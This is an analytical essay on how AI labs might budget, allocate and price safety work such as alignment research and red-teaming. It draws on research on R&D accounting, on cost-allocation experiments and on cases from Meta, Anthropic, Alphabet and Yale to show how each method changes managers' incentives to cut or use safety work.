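Cohn and Wardlaw's findings suggest that hiding safety spending does not protect it. They note that companies do not generally track what they spend on safety, so most of the companies they studied probably had no separate budget line for it. Injuries still rose when money was short. The cuts may have come through maintenance, training and supervision, perhaps without anyone deciding to spend less on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 employees. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve,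 which a company would record in its accounts as ordinary maintenance.

Work can also become less safe when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and safety violations at US metal mines increased substantially when metal prices rose, but that events that raised only a mine's cash flow lowered its injury rate. When each tonne is worth more, a pause for safety loses more revenue. An AI lab with customers waiting for chips is in a similar position, and a safety line that values chips at cost would not show the revenue the lab gives up by using them for safety work.

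### Accounting rules that change the reward for cutting

A smaller group of studies does vary how companies account for long-term spending, although for research in general, not safety. A company that *expenses* research deducts the full cost from this year's profit, while one that *capitalises* it records an asset and deducts the cost over several years. Cancelling $100m of safety research raises the example lab's profit this year by $100m if the lab expenses the work, but by only $20m if it would have spread the cost over five years. To close a $100m gap, the lab would have to cancel $500m of capitalised work, which is more than it spends on safety.

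In 1974 the US Financial Accounting Standards Board required companies to expense their research and development. Bazaz's *The economic effects of FASB Statement No. 2* records the complaint that the rule had hurt small companies that used to capitalise research and had forced them to do less of it. The effect is hard to establish from US data because the rule left few capitalising companies for comparison. *R&D Accounting and Innovation Signaling* (Motohashi, Takada and Tseng, 2025) cites a study of 99 companies that found no significant stock-market reaction to the rule's announcement.

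In *An experimental examination of the effects of SFAS No. 2* (1991), Cooper and Selto ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played managers who chose, over several periods, between research projects and investments in plant and equipment, with research costs either expensed or capitalised. In *R&D Capitalization and Reputation-Driven Real Earnings Management* (2010), Seybert summarises earlier research as showing that companies invest too little in research when they are required to expense it.

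The most direct evidence comes from Britain. Until 2005, UK companies could choose how to treat development costs. International rules then required listed companies to capitalise development costs that met certain conditions, such as technical feasibility and probable future benefits. Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin (2023), in *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency*, compared 134 companies that had to switch to capitalising with 141 that went on expensing. They concentrated on years in which a company would miss a target if it kept research spending at last year's level, but could reach the target by cutting. The share that cut research spending in those years changed as follows:

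| Target and type of company | Under the old rules | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a loss: switched to capitalising | 61% | 33% |
| Avoiding a loss: went on expensing | 53% | 46% |
| Meeting analysts' forecasts: switched to capitalising | 63% | 40% |
| Meeting analysts' forecasts: went on expensing | 50% | 62% |

Both falls among the switching companies were statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither change among the other companies was. The switching companies still managed their profits. They were almost as likely as before to report a lower research expense, but they did so by capitalising a larger share of the cost while the research continued.

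The percentages are raw comparisons between different kinds of companies. Of the companies that switched, 43% were in computer-related industries, while 30% of the others were in medicine. The switching companies were also smaller, younger and more profitable. But both groups had cut research about equally often before the change, which makes the later difference more convincing.

The British result is discouraging for a labelled safety budget. Research was already a recognised category before 2005, but companies still cut it. They cut it less once cuts added less to that year's profit. A separate safety line does not change the incentive to cut, because cutting $100m from safety still adds $100m to profit.

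A lab could judge executives on an internal measure of profit before safety costs, so that cutting safety work would not help them reach their targets. Or it could spread the cost of a large safety project over several years in its internal reports, which the US rule does not cover. But the chief executive would still face investors who read the published profit, so these changes would best protect safety work from cuts by lower-level managers.

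Capitalisation can encourage managers to overinvest, and a prominent safety line might have the same drawback. In Seybert's experiment, business students who had started a research project were more likely to overinvest in it when the company capitalised the cost. Abandoning a capitalised project forces the company to write off the asset, which can damage the manager's reputation. The students who adjusted their behaviour most to impress others were the most likely to overinvest.

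Seybert's article also reported a survey of executives, but he later retracted those data because of concerns about their source. *Experienced Executives' Views of the Effects of R&D Capitalization* repeated the survey with 79 executives, who also expected managers to keep failing projects going when research was capitalised. The head of safety at an AI lab could face similar pressure to keep funding an alignment method that doesn't work, because ending it would shrink the safety line and might look like a retreat. Better ideas could then go unfunded.

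Accounting rules may also affect the kind of research companies do. Motohashi and colleagues studied 1,916 Japanese companies around 2000, when Japan began requiring companies to expense research. Companies that had previously capitalised some of their research then produced significantly more patents, but of moderately lower quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them. Their explanation is that capitalising had let companies signal to investors which projects were good, which the new rule prevented. A single safety total would have the same weakness, because $120m of promising alignment research and $120m of routine work would look identical.

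### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Evidence from technology companies comes mostly from journalism, and some of the most detailed is about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents about scam advertising, in a series reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135m out of $90bn.

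According to another document, Meta earned $3.5bn every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, so the limit was about 4% of that revenue. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake also counted towards the limit. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 0.15% figure came from a document projecting revenue and was not a hard limit. He also said that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach.

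If Reuters's account is right, Meta made one cost of safety, lost sales, highly visible, and its managers used the figure to contain that cost. The example lab's $300m leaves out lost sales. Under a 0.15% limit, the lab could lose at most $15m of revenue a year through enforcement. If customers who broke its rules brought in 5% of sales, the low end of Anthropic's estimate for its own business, the lab could act against only 3% of the revenue from those customers.

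A limit can also work as an allowance, because a team with permission to lose $135m may not have to argue over each advertiser. Nobody knows how much Meta would have let the team lose without a limit. Meta used similar measurements to set goals for reducing scams. It estimated that scams and other banned advertising brought in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, and aimed to cut that share to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive".

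Reuters also described a Meta team that dealt with fraudulent advertisers in China. In the second half of 2024, the team helped cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta's annual revenue from China was about $18bn, so the ten-point fall was worth roughly $1.8bn a year. Meta then asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025, the share was back up to about 16%. One document linked the pause to a change of strategy and to follow-up from the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure.

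The team's success would have appeared in Meta's accounts mainly as lost sales, while the money it saved users from losing to scams would not have appeared at all. This would have made the team hard to defend with financial figures alone, though it may not be why Meta closed the team.

Reuters reported that Meta had earlier put so many resources into virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to restrict their use of its computing systems and merely "keep the lights on". According to a planning document for early 2023, Meta had also laid off everyone on a team that handled advertisers' complaints about the misuse of their brands. Stone acknowledged the layoffs but said that Meta had since substantially increased the number of staff working on scam advertising.

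### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are an example of pressure on margins at an AI lab. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8bn, up 45% from the previous quarter. Sacra reports an operating margin of minus 3%, or a loss of about $0.5bn on that revenue, and an adjusted margin of 15%, or a profit of about $2.5bn. The difference is stock-based pay and charitable contributions. Mowshowitz, writing in late October, cites Bloomberg for an adjusted margin of 11%, but Sacra's figure draws on the amended filing, which came later.

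What executives would cut depends on which of these figures they are trying to improve. A safety researcher's stock grants lower the operating result but not the adjusted margin, while salary and the chips the researcher uses lower both. An executive with a target for adjusted margin therefore gains relatively little by dismissing a researcher paid mostly in stock, and more by taking away the researcher's compute.

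By a rough estimate, cancelling all of Anthropic's safety research would have recovered only about half of the margin it lost that quarter. Returning the adjusted margin to the previous quarter's 19% would have taken about $670m. Safety research used roughly $300m to $400m of compute, assuming that between half and two-thirds of the quarter's compute bill went to research and that safety took 6% of that, as in Anthropic's July measurement. In the example lab, by contrast, cutting a third of the safety budget closes the whole gap. The $5bn of expensive short-term compute offered Anthropic much more room for savings.

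Anthropic was not short of money either. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141bn and still had $131bn, so Cohn and Wardlaw's findings about companies that struggle to finance themselves hardly apply to it. The research on earnings targets will become more relevant if Anthropic completes its share offering and analysts start to publish quarterly forecasts. In a study of the opposite change, cited in the UCLA review, companies had better safety records in the two years after private-equity firms took them private. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, investors may be less prepared to accept those costs in a bad quarter.

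Outsiders who cannot see a lab's safety spending may have to judge it from news that a safety team has closed or that its members have left, which is hard to interpret. The example lab could close its central safety group and move everyone into product teams, where they might continue the same work or gradually shift to building features. It could also keep the group and its name but take away half its chips. Executives can call a team's closure a reorganisation, and outsiders would have little to check that claim against, just as they have little to check Meta's statement that its China team was temporary.

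A separate line would help here if it tracked spending on safety work, whichever team did it. If the example lab's safety line stayed at $300m after the group closed, the lab's explanation that it had reorganised would be credible. If the line fell to $200m in a year when the lab was $100m short of its profit target, the board would have good reason to ask whether the lab had cut safety spending to meet the target.

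## Dividing the cost of safety work among products

Executives can cut a separate safety line to reach a profit target, so the example lab might instead divide the cost among its product teams by a rule, a method called cost allocation. The rule uses a measure such as revenue, headcount or floor space, called the allocation base. Unlike a price per use, a charge based on revenue stays the same when a team orders one fewer evaluation. The lab's overall operating profit remains $300m in every case.

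Companies commonly charge managers for costs they cannot control, though textbooks often advise against it. *An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Insulating and Non-Insulating Cost Allocations* (Brown, Sprinkle and Way, 2020) mentions that Amazon charges its divisions for certain facilities by square footage, and that IBM divides its advertising costs among divisions according to their gross profit.

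### Zimmerman's two explanations

Jerold Zimmerman asked in 1979 why companies allocate costs, and suggested two uses for the practice. One is as a lump-sum tax on managers. If a manager's pay depends on reported profit, a fixed charge lowers that pay slightly, and the manager then spends less on perks such as a larger office or unnecessary staff.

*Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation* (Cohen and Loeb, 1987) reviews the objections to this idea. Zimmerman and later writers noted that a manager who dislikes the tax may find another job. The accounting scholar Stanley Baiman remarked that such a tax is not really a cost allocation, because it is unrelated to whether any shared cost exists or how large it is.

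Baiman's remark applies to safety work too. The example lab could discourage perquisites equally well by charging its product teams for the legal department, so the tax argument is not a reason to fund alignment research. The charge might also reduce safety work outside the central safety group, because a coding-agent manager charged $110m may give up some of the team's own safety testing as well as the larger office.

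Zimmerman's other explanation is that an allocation can stand in for costs that are hard to observe. When one department uses a central service, the others may wait longer or get worse service, and the company may have to expand sooner. Ordinary accounts do not record these effects as they happen, but a charge can approximate them. *Cost Allocation Revisited* supports this argument for shared systems that become congested, such as computing facilities. It finds that when a resource manager has to choose capacity before knowing demand, allocating the cost, with the help of anonymous reports, leads to both the right capacity and the right use of it.

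This kind of congestion can occur with an AI lab's evaluators. If the coding-agent team books them for three weeks before a launch, the API team may have to postpone its own launch. But a charge based on revenue stays the same when a team books the evaluators, so it cannot discourage unnecessary bookings. Alignment research fits the argument even less well. If researchers find a way to stop models from deceiving users, all three product teams can adopt it without waiting for each other.

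A product can also impose risk on the rest of the lab. A serious incident with the coding agent might lead to an investigation or a halt in training that also reduces the chat app's sales. Charging each product according to its measured risk could approximate that cost, but the amount would be wrong because the charges add up to the safety budget rather than the expected harm. If the lab closed its central safety group, the charges would fall to zero even though the risk had risen.

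In Cohen and Loeb's more general model, each division manager knows the local market and decides how hard to work, and head office supplies as much of a central product as the managers order. They proved that some ways of dividing the full cost leave the company better off than charging nothing, because managers learn from the charge that the product is scarce and are encouraged to work harder. But these managers profit from what they order and tend to order too much when there is no charge. Product teams at an AI lab may want too little safety testing, and a charge would then lead them to order even less.

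### The $220m under two rules

The example lab could divide the central safety group's $220m by revenue or by measured risk. The calculation excludes the $80m for running classifiers because that already counts as a cost of serving each product's customers. The risk shares below are assumptions, but in practice the lab might derive them from the serious failures its testers find, weighted by the damage each could do.

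| Product team | Revenue ($m) | Charge by revenue ($m) | Share of measured risk | Charge by risk ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 5,000 | 110 | 70% | 154 |
| Chat app | 3,000 | 66 | 10% | 22 |
| API | 2,000 | 44 | 20% | 44 |

A team pays more under the revenue rule when its revenue grows. Another $100m of sales would add $1.1m to the coding-agent team's charge and take the same amount off the other two teams' charges. A team that made its product much safer without selling more would save nothing.

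The risk rule rewards safer products. Suppose the three teams have risk scores of 70, 10 and 20, and the coding-agent team reduces its score from 70 to 50. Its share of the cost falls to 62.5%, and its charge falls by $16.5m to $137.5m. The chat and API teams then pay $16.5m more between them, although their products have not changed. If all three teams halved their scores, no team would save anything, because the rule depends only on relative risk.

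A team can also lower its score without making its product safer. If the score counts the failures that red-teamers find, a product manager can save money by giving them less time or access, or by disputing which failures are serious. Lowering its score by one point would save the coding-agent team about $0.7m, enough to make a long dispute worthwhile.

Changing from the revenue rule to the risk rule would cost the coding-agent team $44m and save the chat team $44m, so these two teams have reason to lobby for different rules. The API team pays $44m under both. But all three teams would pay less if the total were smaller. If the lab cut $20m from the central safety group, the coding-agent team would save $10m under the revenue rule and $14m under the risk rule. The risk rule therefore gives the team with the most dangerous product the most to gain from shrinking the safety group.

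Allocated costs can also mislead a lab about which products to keep. If the API made a $30m profit before its $44m safety charge, it would show a $14m loss afterwards. Closing the API would lose the $30m but save little of the $44m, since most of the safety group's work would continue. The coding-agent and chat teams would then have to cover the cost. If the total stayed at $220m and the lab divided it by revenue, the coding-agent team's share would be $137.5m and the chat team's $82.5m.

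### A manager who bears the cost without the benefit

Suppose the central safety group asks for another $10m for alignment research, which the lab expects to prevent $30m in losses from incidents, for a net gain of $20m. Under the revenue rule, the coding-agent team is charged half of any extra safety spending, so its reported profit would fall by $5m. The accounts don't record avoided incidents, so the team would probably get no credit for the $30m. A manager whose bonus depends on reported profit would then have a reason to oppose the request, even if they believed the research was worthwhile.

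More generally, suppose a manager is charged a share *a* of a cost *C* and gets credit for a share *b* of the benefit *B*. The manager's reported results improve only if *bB* is greater than *aC*. In this example, the coding-agent manager would need credit for more than a sixth of the $30m under the revenue rule, or more than 23% of it under the risk rule. If the lab did not allocate the cost, *a* would be zero and the manager would have no accounting reason to object. These figures exclude harm to people outside the lab.

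Opposition from product managers matters only if they influence the safety budget, and they may do so informally even when the chief executive sets it. Their involvement could also be useful, because a manager who pays $110m a year has a reason to ask what the safety group is doing, which might expose weak projects. But the same manager will probably prefer work that helps the coding agent this year to research on models the lab has not yet built.

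### Paying teams to use the safety group

Most allocation rules charge managers more when they use more of a central resource. In *Variable Cost Allocation in a Principal/Agent Model*, Magee (1988) modelled a case where this can be the wrong approach. Head office can see how much of the resource a manager uses but not how hard the manager works, and only the manager knows how useful the resource is. The best pay scheme in the model depends on how much of the resource the manager uses, and in some circumstances it pays the manager more for using more.

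Managers may want to avoid red-teaming because it can delay a launch and leaves the product team with a list of flaws to fix. Charging the team for the exercise gives them another reason to avoid it. The lab could instead add $500,000 to the team's profit in its internal accounts each time the team completes an exercise. It would then need to check that teams were not ordering easy exercises to collect the credit.

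The safety group also needs accurate forecasts, because it has to hire evaluators months before a launch. Product teams will tend to forecast low if they expect to pay according to their forecasts, and high if they pay nothing and want to reserve evaluators' time. *On the Allocation of Fixed and Variable Costs from Service Departments* (Magee and Balachandran, 1987) compares three methods of encouraging both honest forecasts and efficient use of a service, one of them a modified Soviet incentive scheme, and sets out the conditions under which each succeeds.

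According to *Efficient Cost Allocation*, an efficient rule must reflect the company's underlying cost structure. The example lab's $60m evaluation cost probably rises with the number of models it releases, so it would be sensible to divide that cost among products by their number of releases. The $120m for alignment research hardly depends on what any product team does this year. The lab could still charge the teams for it to influence their behaviour, but the charges would not measure what each product had cost.

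### Charges that depend on other teams' results

Under the revenue rule, each team's charge depends partly on how much the others sell. If the coding agent's revenue fell by $1bn, its charge would drop from $110m to about $98m, and the chat and API teams would pay the other $12m. Brown and colleagues call this a non-insulating allocation. The lab could make the allocation insulating by fixing each team's share in January, so that a team's charge would not depend on how the teams performed relative to each other that year.

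To compare the two, Brown and colleagues recruited 213 people online and paired them as managers of two equal divisions in an imaginary company. In each of 15 rounds, participants chose between two projects with the same expected return but different levels of risk. The company had common costs of 100 each round, which some pairs split equally and others split in proportion to each division's income that round. Participants earned money according to their division's profit in one round, chosen at random.

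Each participant then received 50 tokens to keep or put into a shared pot. A kept token was worth 4 cents to its owner, while a token in the pot paid 3 cents to each member of the pair. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 1 cent but raised the pair's combined earnings by 2 cents.

| Average result | Equal split (insulating) | Split by income (non-insulating) |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier projects chosen, out of 15 | 6.58 | 7.46 |
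| Identification with the pair, from 0 to 10 | 4.40 | 5.04 |
| Perceived fairness of the rule, from 0 to 10 | 6.83 | 5.87 |
| Tokens put into the shared pot, out of 50 | 20.18 | 22.10 |

Participants whose costs depended on income took more risks, probably because a division whose project did badly passed part of its costs to its partner. They also felt closer to their partners but thought the rule was less fair, even when costs were almost equal on average. These two effects pushed cooperation in opposite directions, and the difference in tokens was not statistically significant.

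The extra risk-taking is a reason for caution about charging for safety work by revenue, but the experiment involved only financial risk, though a manager who gambles on an early launch may take a safety risk too. In the two sample choices that Brown and colleagues published, the shared cost was between 47% and 71% of the pair's combined expected income, whereas the example lab's $220m is only 4.4% of the $5bn left after the cost of serving customers. The difference in risk-taking also disappeared among the third of participants who identified most strongly with their pair.

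Fixed shares therefore look like the better choice for safety costs, especially since participants thought the equal split was fairer. Product managers who think a charge is unfair may resent the safety group behind it. But a team whose sales collapse still owes the full amount, and may cut its own testing to save money.

### Allocation bases that companies chose for their effects

Companies sometimes choose an allocation base to change how people behave. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *challenging accounting* lists rewarding effective behaviour and taxing undesirable actions among the reasons for allocating fixed costs to products. Toshiro Hiromoto made Japanese examples of this well known in a 1988 article. According to a summary by Webb (2001), Hitachi allocated overhead by hours of direct labour (work done directly on the product) because it wanted managers to reduce labour and automate.

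This would work because replacing labour appears to save more than it does. If direct labour makes up 5% of a factory's costs and overhead 50%, each dollar of labour is charged $10 of overhead. A manager who replaces a dollar of labour with a machine appears to save $11, before paying for the machine, although the factory's overhead has not fallen. Hitachi also charged extra overhead to products with non-standard parts, which gave designers a reason to use standard ones.

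Using direct labour as the base does not prove that a company had such a plan. Harvard Business Review's *One Cost System Isn't Enough* notes that many companies continued to use it even though direct labour could be less than 5% of manufacturing costs. Accounting rules let them do so when valuing inventory, and some had probably never considered the effect on automation. Hiromoto wanted companies to consider it, and wrote in *Strategic Management Accounting* (2004) that accounting systems must motivate all employees to pursue the company's strategy.

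In the 1980s the portables division of Tektronix, an American maker of electronic measuring instruments, began using part numbers to charge products for the cost of buying and handling parts. Under such a system, the company divides that cost equally among the kinds of part it stocks. If 5,000 kinds of part cost $5m a year to handle, each kind carries $1,000. A part that the factory uses 50,000 times a year then costs 2 cents more per unit, while one that it uses 100 times costs $10 more. Engineers who see these figures have good reason to design with common parts.

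The division adopted the charge as part of a wider improvement programme, after cheaper Japanese instruments caused it heavy losses. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Accounting for Continuous Improvement* reports that between 1983 and 1987 the average production cycle fell from 25 weeks to seven days, and the number of suppliers from 1,500 to fewer than 200. The charge may well have helped reduce the number of suppliers, but it can't explain the whole improvement.

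An AI lab could treat versions of its models as Tektronix treated parts. If the central safety group spent $60m a year evaluating 30 versions, the lab would charge product teams $2m for each one. A team that offers four similar versions would have a reason to retire two of them, and the evaluators could test the remaining versions more thoroughly. But the charge might also discourage the team from releasing a separate, more restricted version for teenagers.

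Kenneth Merchant and Michael Shields defended deliberately inaccurate cost figures in a 1993 article, *When and Why to Measure Costs Less Accurately to Improve Decision Making*. A company might, for example, overstate the cost of something it wants managers to use less. In an AI lab, this could backfire when other people read the figures. If the lab doubled the charge for each version, its product reports would show $120m of evaluation costs instead of $60m, and a finance chief looking for savings might mistake the larger figure for the true cost.

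Famous cases are weak evidence of how often these methods work, because writers tend to choose companies that succeeded and rarely cover charges that changed nothing. Companies also tend to invest in better cost accounting when profits are poor, according to CAUL OER Collective's *The Value of Cost Information*, so some of the successful ones would probably have recovered without it.

Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to allocation rules. Brown and colleagues found that the rule alone changed people's choices, though by less than one risky project in 15. That supports the general claim behind the Hitachi and Tektronix cases, but it doesn't suggest that a lab should expect results like Tektronix's. The researchers also fixed the shared cost at 100, so participants could not lobby to reduce it. In a lab, product teams could lobby for a smaller safety budget, and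 neither the cases nor the experiment shows how much difference that would make.

### Alphabet's shared AI research

Google's parent company, Alphabet, leaves the cost of some of its AI research out of its products' results. According to *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for 2025, Alphabet has centralised certain advanced AI research and the development of the frontier models its businesses use. It reports these costs under "Alphabet-level activities" (formerly "Corporate Costs, Unallocated"), separately from Google Services, Google Cloud and the smaller businesses it calls Other Bets.

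According to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, the company charges its business segments for other shared costs, including technical infrastructure and offices, generally by usage, headcount or revenue. If it treats safety work the same way, the cost of the chips that screen Google Cloud customers' requests counts against Google Cloud's profit, while the cost of alignment research on Gemini does not. This is an inference, because Alphabet's definition of the central category does not mention safety. US rules require companies to base their published segments on the reports that top management uses, so Alphabet's executives probably see a similar division.

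The arrangement makes the products look more profitable than if they were charged the full cost of the models behind them. Google Cloud had operating income of $11.12bn on revenue of $30.71bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is a margin of 36%. Each $1bn of shared AI research charged to Google Cloud would reduce its margin by about three percentage points without changing Alphabet's total operating income of $40.58bn.

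Outsiders cannot work out the research cost from the central total either. According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, the total also includes philanthropy, some finance, personnel and legal costs, certain fines, severance pay, and gains or losses from hedging revenue. A large fine could hide a cut in research spending, and any safety spending in the total would be even harder to find.

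Keeping these costs out of product results probably protects the research from some internal opposition, because Google Cloud's managers would not improve their segment's reported profit by persuading Alphabet to do less of it. They also have less reason to ask whether the research is worth its cost.

Alphabet could add a charge for risk, since it already collects some of the necessary information. On an investor call about AI responsibility, it described a company-wide classification of AI risks and internal testing teams whose findings inform its safety policies and baseline requirements. But a baseline requirement can make a product team fix a dangerous flaw even if the team pays nothing for the testing, and it gives the team's manager no reason to want a smaller safety budget.

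Safety researchers who are funded centrally still compete with model training for the same central money and chips. The paused Google projects that Andrew Dai described to Bloomberg lost their compute to a training run, and they would not have got it back if their cost had been kept out of Google Cloud's results.

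## Charging product teams for safety services by use

Under a transfer price, a product team pays for each hour of red-teaming it books, rather than a share of costs based on its revenue. This gives the team a reason not to waste the red-teamers' time, but also a reason to test less. How much less depends on the price, and economists have had a standard rule for setting it since the 1950s.

### The marginal-cost rule

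Hirshleifer (1956) argues in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* that a company should charge its own divisions the market price for a service or, if there is no market price, the marginal cost, which is the cost of providing one more unit of the service.

Suppose a product team gains *V*(*q*) from *q* hours of red-teaming because it has fewer faults to repair and loses fewer customers. Each extra hour costs the lab *c*, and the lab charges the team *p* for it. The lab does best if the team adds hours until one more is worth *c*, or *V*′(*q*) = *c*. The team considers only its own bill, so it stops when one more hour is worth *p*, or *V*′(*q*) = *p*. The team therefore makes the best choice for the lab when *p* = *c*. Fixed costs don't affect the best price, because the lab pays them however many hours the team books.

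Marginal cost includes opportunity cost, the value of whatever the lab gives up. If the red-teamers have no free hours, each hour they spend on the coding agent takes an hour from the API team, and the price should rise until the teams want no more hours than the red-teamers can supply.

Many companies instead charge some form of average cost. Bonin (1978) noted in *On the manipulation of transfer prices in a static environment* that this was the more common practice among Western corporations, although economists generally accepted Hirshleifer's solution. One likely reason is that an accountant can easily calculate average cost by dividing last year's total by last year's hours. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* points out that Hirshleifer's analysis also leaves out how little a company's central managers may know, and they often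 don't know what one more hour would cost.

### How full-cost pricing can empty a service

The example lab spends $40m a year on red-teaming. Assume that $24m of this is fixed, for tools and permanent staff, that each hour of testing costs another $400, and that the three product teams together want 50,000 hours, with 25 fewer for each dollar of the hourly price. At $400 an hour they buy 40,000 hours, which cost the lab $16m on top of the fixed $24m.

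A finance chief might object that the teams are paying $16m for a service that costs $40m. The full cost is $1,000 an hour, so the lab raises the price to $1,000. The teams now buy only 25,000 hours, and the fixed cost falls on fewer of them. If the lab recalculates the price each year, this happens:

| Price per hour ($) | Hours the teams buy | Full cost per hour at that volume ($) |
|---|---|---|
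| 400 | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 1,360 |
| 1,360 | 16,000 | 1,900 |
| 1,900 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | – |

No single hourly price would have covered the cost. The lab could collect at most $16m above its hourly costs, by charging $1,200 an hour, and that would leave $8m of the fixed cost uncovered. The service was still worth having, because at the original 40,000 hours the teams gained $48m from testing that cost $40m.

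The first increase causes much of the loss. It removes 15,000 hours of red-teaming that were worth an average of $700 each to the teams and cost the lab only $400 each, for a net loss of $4.5m. The reports would look better, however, because the lab's spending on red-teaming falls by $6m and the teams pay for a larger share of what remains.

The lab could avoid this by charging $400 an hour and either paying the $24m centrally or dividing it among the teams by a fixed rule. Dividing the $24m among the teams each year would give managers a reason to want a smaller red team, but it would not discourage them from using the one they have.

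The price also affects what kind of red team the lab builds. In the model of Magee and Balachandran, a service department chooses its mix of fixed and variable costs after hearing the other departments' forecasts. Suppose the example lab could buy automated attack tools for $6m a year that cut the cost of each red-team hour by $200. The tools would save $8m at 40,000 hours but only $5m at 25,000 hours, which is less than their price. A lab that charges full cost might therefore reject the tools because its price had reduced demand.

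The straight-line demand curve is made up, and real product teams might respond much less to price. Demand also wouldn't disappear at a lab that requires a minimum amount of red-teaming before any release, although a team paying $1,900 an hour would probably buy only the minimum.

### When testing also protects outsiders

Hirshleifer's rule assumes that the buyer receives the whole benefit of the service. When a red-teamer finds that the coding agent can help an intruder break into a hospital's computers, the finding protects the hospital, and most of that benefit never appears in the product team's results.

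Let *e* be the benefit to outsiders from one more hour of testing. A lab that counts this benefit should add hours until *V*′(*q*) + *e* = *c*. The team still stops where *V*′(*q*) = *p*, so the right price is *c* − *e*. If *e* is greater than *c*, the price is negative, and the lab should pay the team to accept testing.

With *c* at $400 and *e* at $600, the right price is minus $200 an hour, and the teams use 55,000 hours. They would have stopped at 50,000 if testing were free, because beyond that point the delays and the engineers' time cost them more than they gain. The results at four prices, in millions of dollars, are:

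| Price per hour ($) | Hours used | Gain to the lab after all costs | Benefit to outsiders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 3.5 | 15 | 18.5 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 50,000 | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| −200 | 55,000 | 3.5 | 33 | 36.5 |

The payments themselves don't affect the lab's profit, because one part of the lab pays another. But paying teams $200 an hour to use testing leaves the lab $4.5m worse off than charging them $400, because the teams use 15,000 more hours than they need for their own purposes. Charging $1,000 an hour loses the lab the same amount and gives outsiders $18m less protection. A lab that already charges the full cost of $1,000 could therefore switch to paying teams $200 at no further loss.

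A lab that cares only about its own profit would still choose $400. It might go somewhat lower if testing one product helps its other products, for example when red-teamers find a flaw in a model that the coding agent and the chat app share. The team that books the test doesn't get that benefit either, but other teams in the lab do.

The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows *e*. If the true figure were $200, the right price would be $200, and paying teams to test would waste $2m. Free testing is less sensitive to errors in estimating *e*, since it falls $0.5m short of the best result whether *e* is $600 or $200. It is also simpler to run, because the lab doesn't have to check whether teams are booking pointless hours to collect a payment.

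### Charging for risk instead of testing

A lab can get the same amount of testing by charging product teams for the risk that testing reduces. If each hour of red-teaming lowers the expected harm to outsiders by $600, and the lab charges the teams for that harm, each hour saves a team $600 in risk charges on top of its usual benefits. At a price of $400 an hour, the teams again use 55,000 hours.

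Charging product teams only for testing makes caution more expensive, while charging them only for risk makes dangerous products more expensive. Unlike an hourly charge for testing, a risk charge also rewards precautions that need no red-teamers, such as letting the coding agent read a customer's files but not delete them.

Charging a price per unit of risk also differs from dividing a fixed safety budget among teams in proportion to their risk. Suppose the example lab charges $2.2m for each point of measured risk, and the three products start with 70, 10 and 20 points. The charges total $220m, the same as under the division rule. If the coding-agent team lowers its score from 70 to 50, it saves $44m, compared with $16.5m under the division rule, and the other teams' charges stay the same. If all three teams halve their scores, they all pay half as much. The lab then collects only $110m,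 but it doesn't have to cut the safety group's budget, because that budget doesn't have to equal the charges.

Risk is harder to measure than red-teaming hours. The product team often knows the most about its product's weaknesses, and a charge based on risk gives it a reason not to report them. *Transfer Pricing Reconsidered* (Ronen, 1992) defended a pricing scheme for divisions that impose costs or benefits on one another. Groves and Loeb had criticised the original 1974 scheme and suggested centralising decisions to fix its problems. Ronen argued that the divisions would report truthfully unless they coordinated with each other. Coordination is a serious possibility in a lab with three product teams whose heads probably meet every week.

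A charge also works only if the team that pays it can change what it is being charged for. The coding-agent team controls which tools its agent can use, but another group trained the underlying model. If most of the risk comes from the model, the lab should charge the group that trains it, because the product team cannot fix it.

### Yale's carbon charge

Yale University has tested an internal charge for harm. From December 2015 to May 2016, it charged some of its buildings $40 per ton of carbon dioxide from the energy they used. The $40 was the US government's estimate of the damage each ton does to society, most of which falls on people outside Yale. Kenneth Gillingham, Stefano Carattini and Daniel Esty reported the results in *Nature* in 2017.

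According to the Electrochemical Society's *To Cut Power Use, Put a Price Tag on Carbon*, Yale randomly assigned 20 buildings to four groups:

- One group faced no carbon price.
- One paid the charge, with 20% of the revenue set aside for energy efficiency.
- One paid the charge and could get money back by cutting emissions at least 1% below past levels.
- One paid the charge and could get money back by making a larger percentage cut than the average building in the pilot.

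The buildings that paid reduced their energy use more than those that didn't. Some managers turned the heating down by one degree, while others bought motion sensors or better light bulbs. The New York Times' *Yale Tries a Carbon Tax* (2017) reports that residential halls offered students prizes for saving energy, and that some managers discovered their systems were heating empty buildings.

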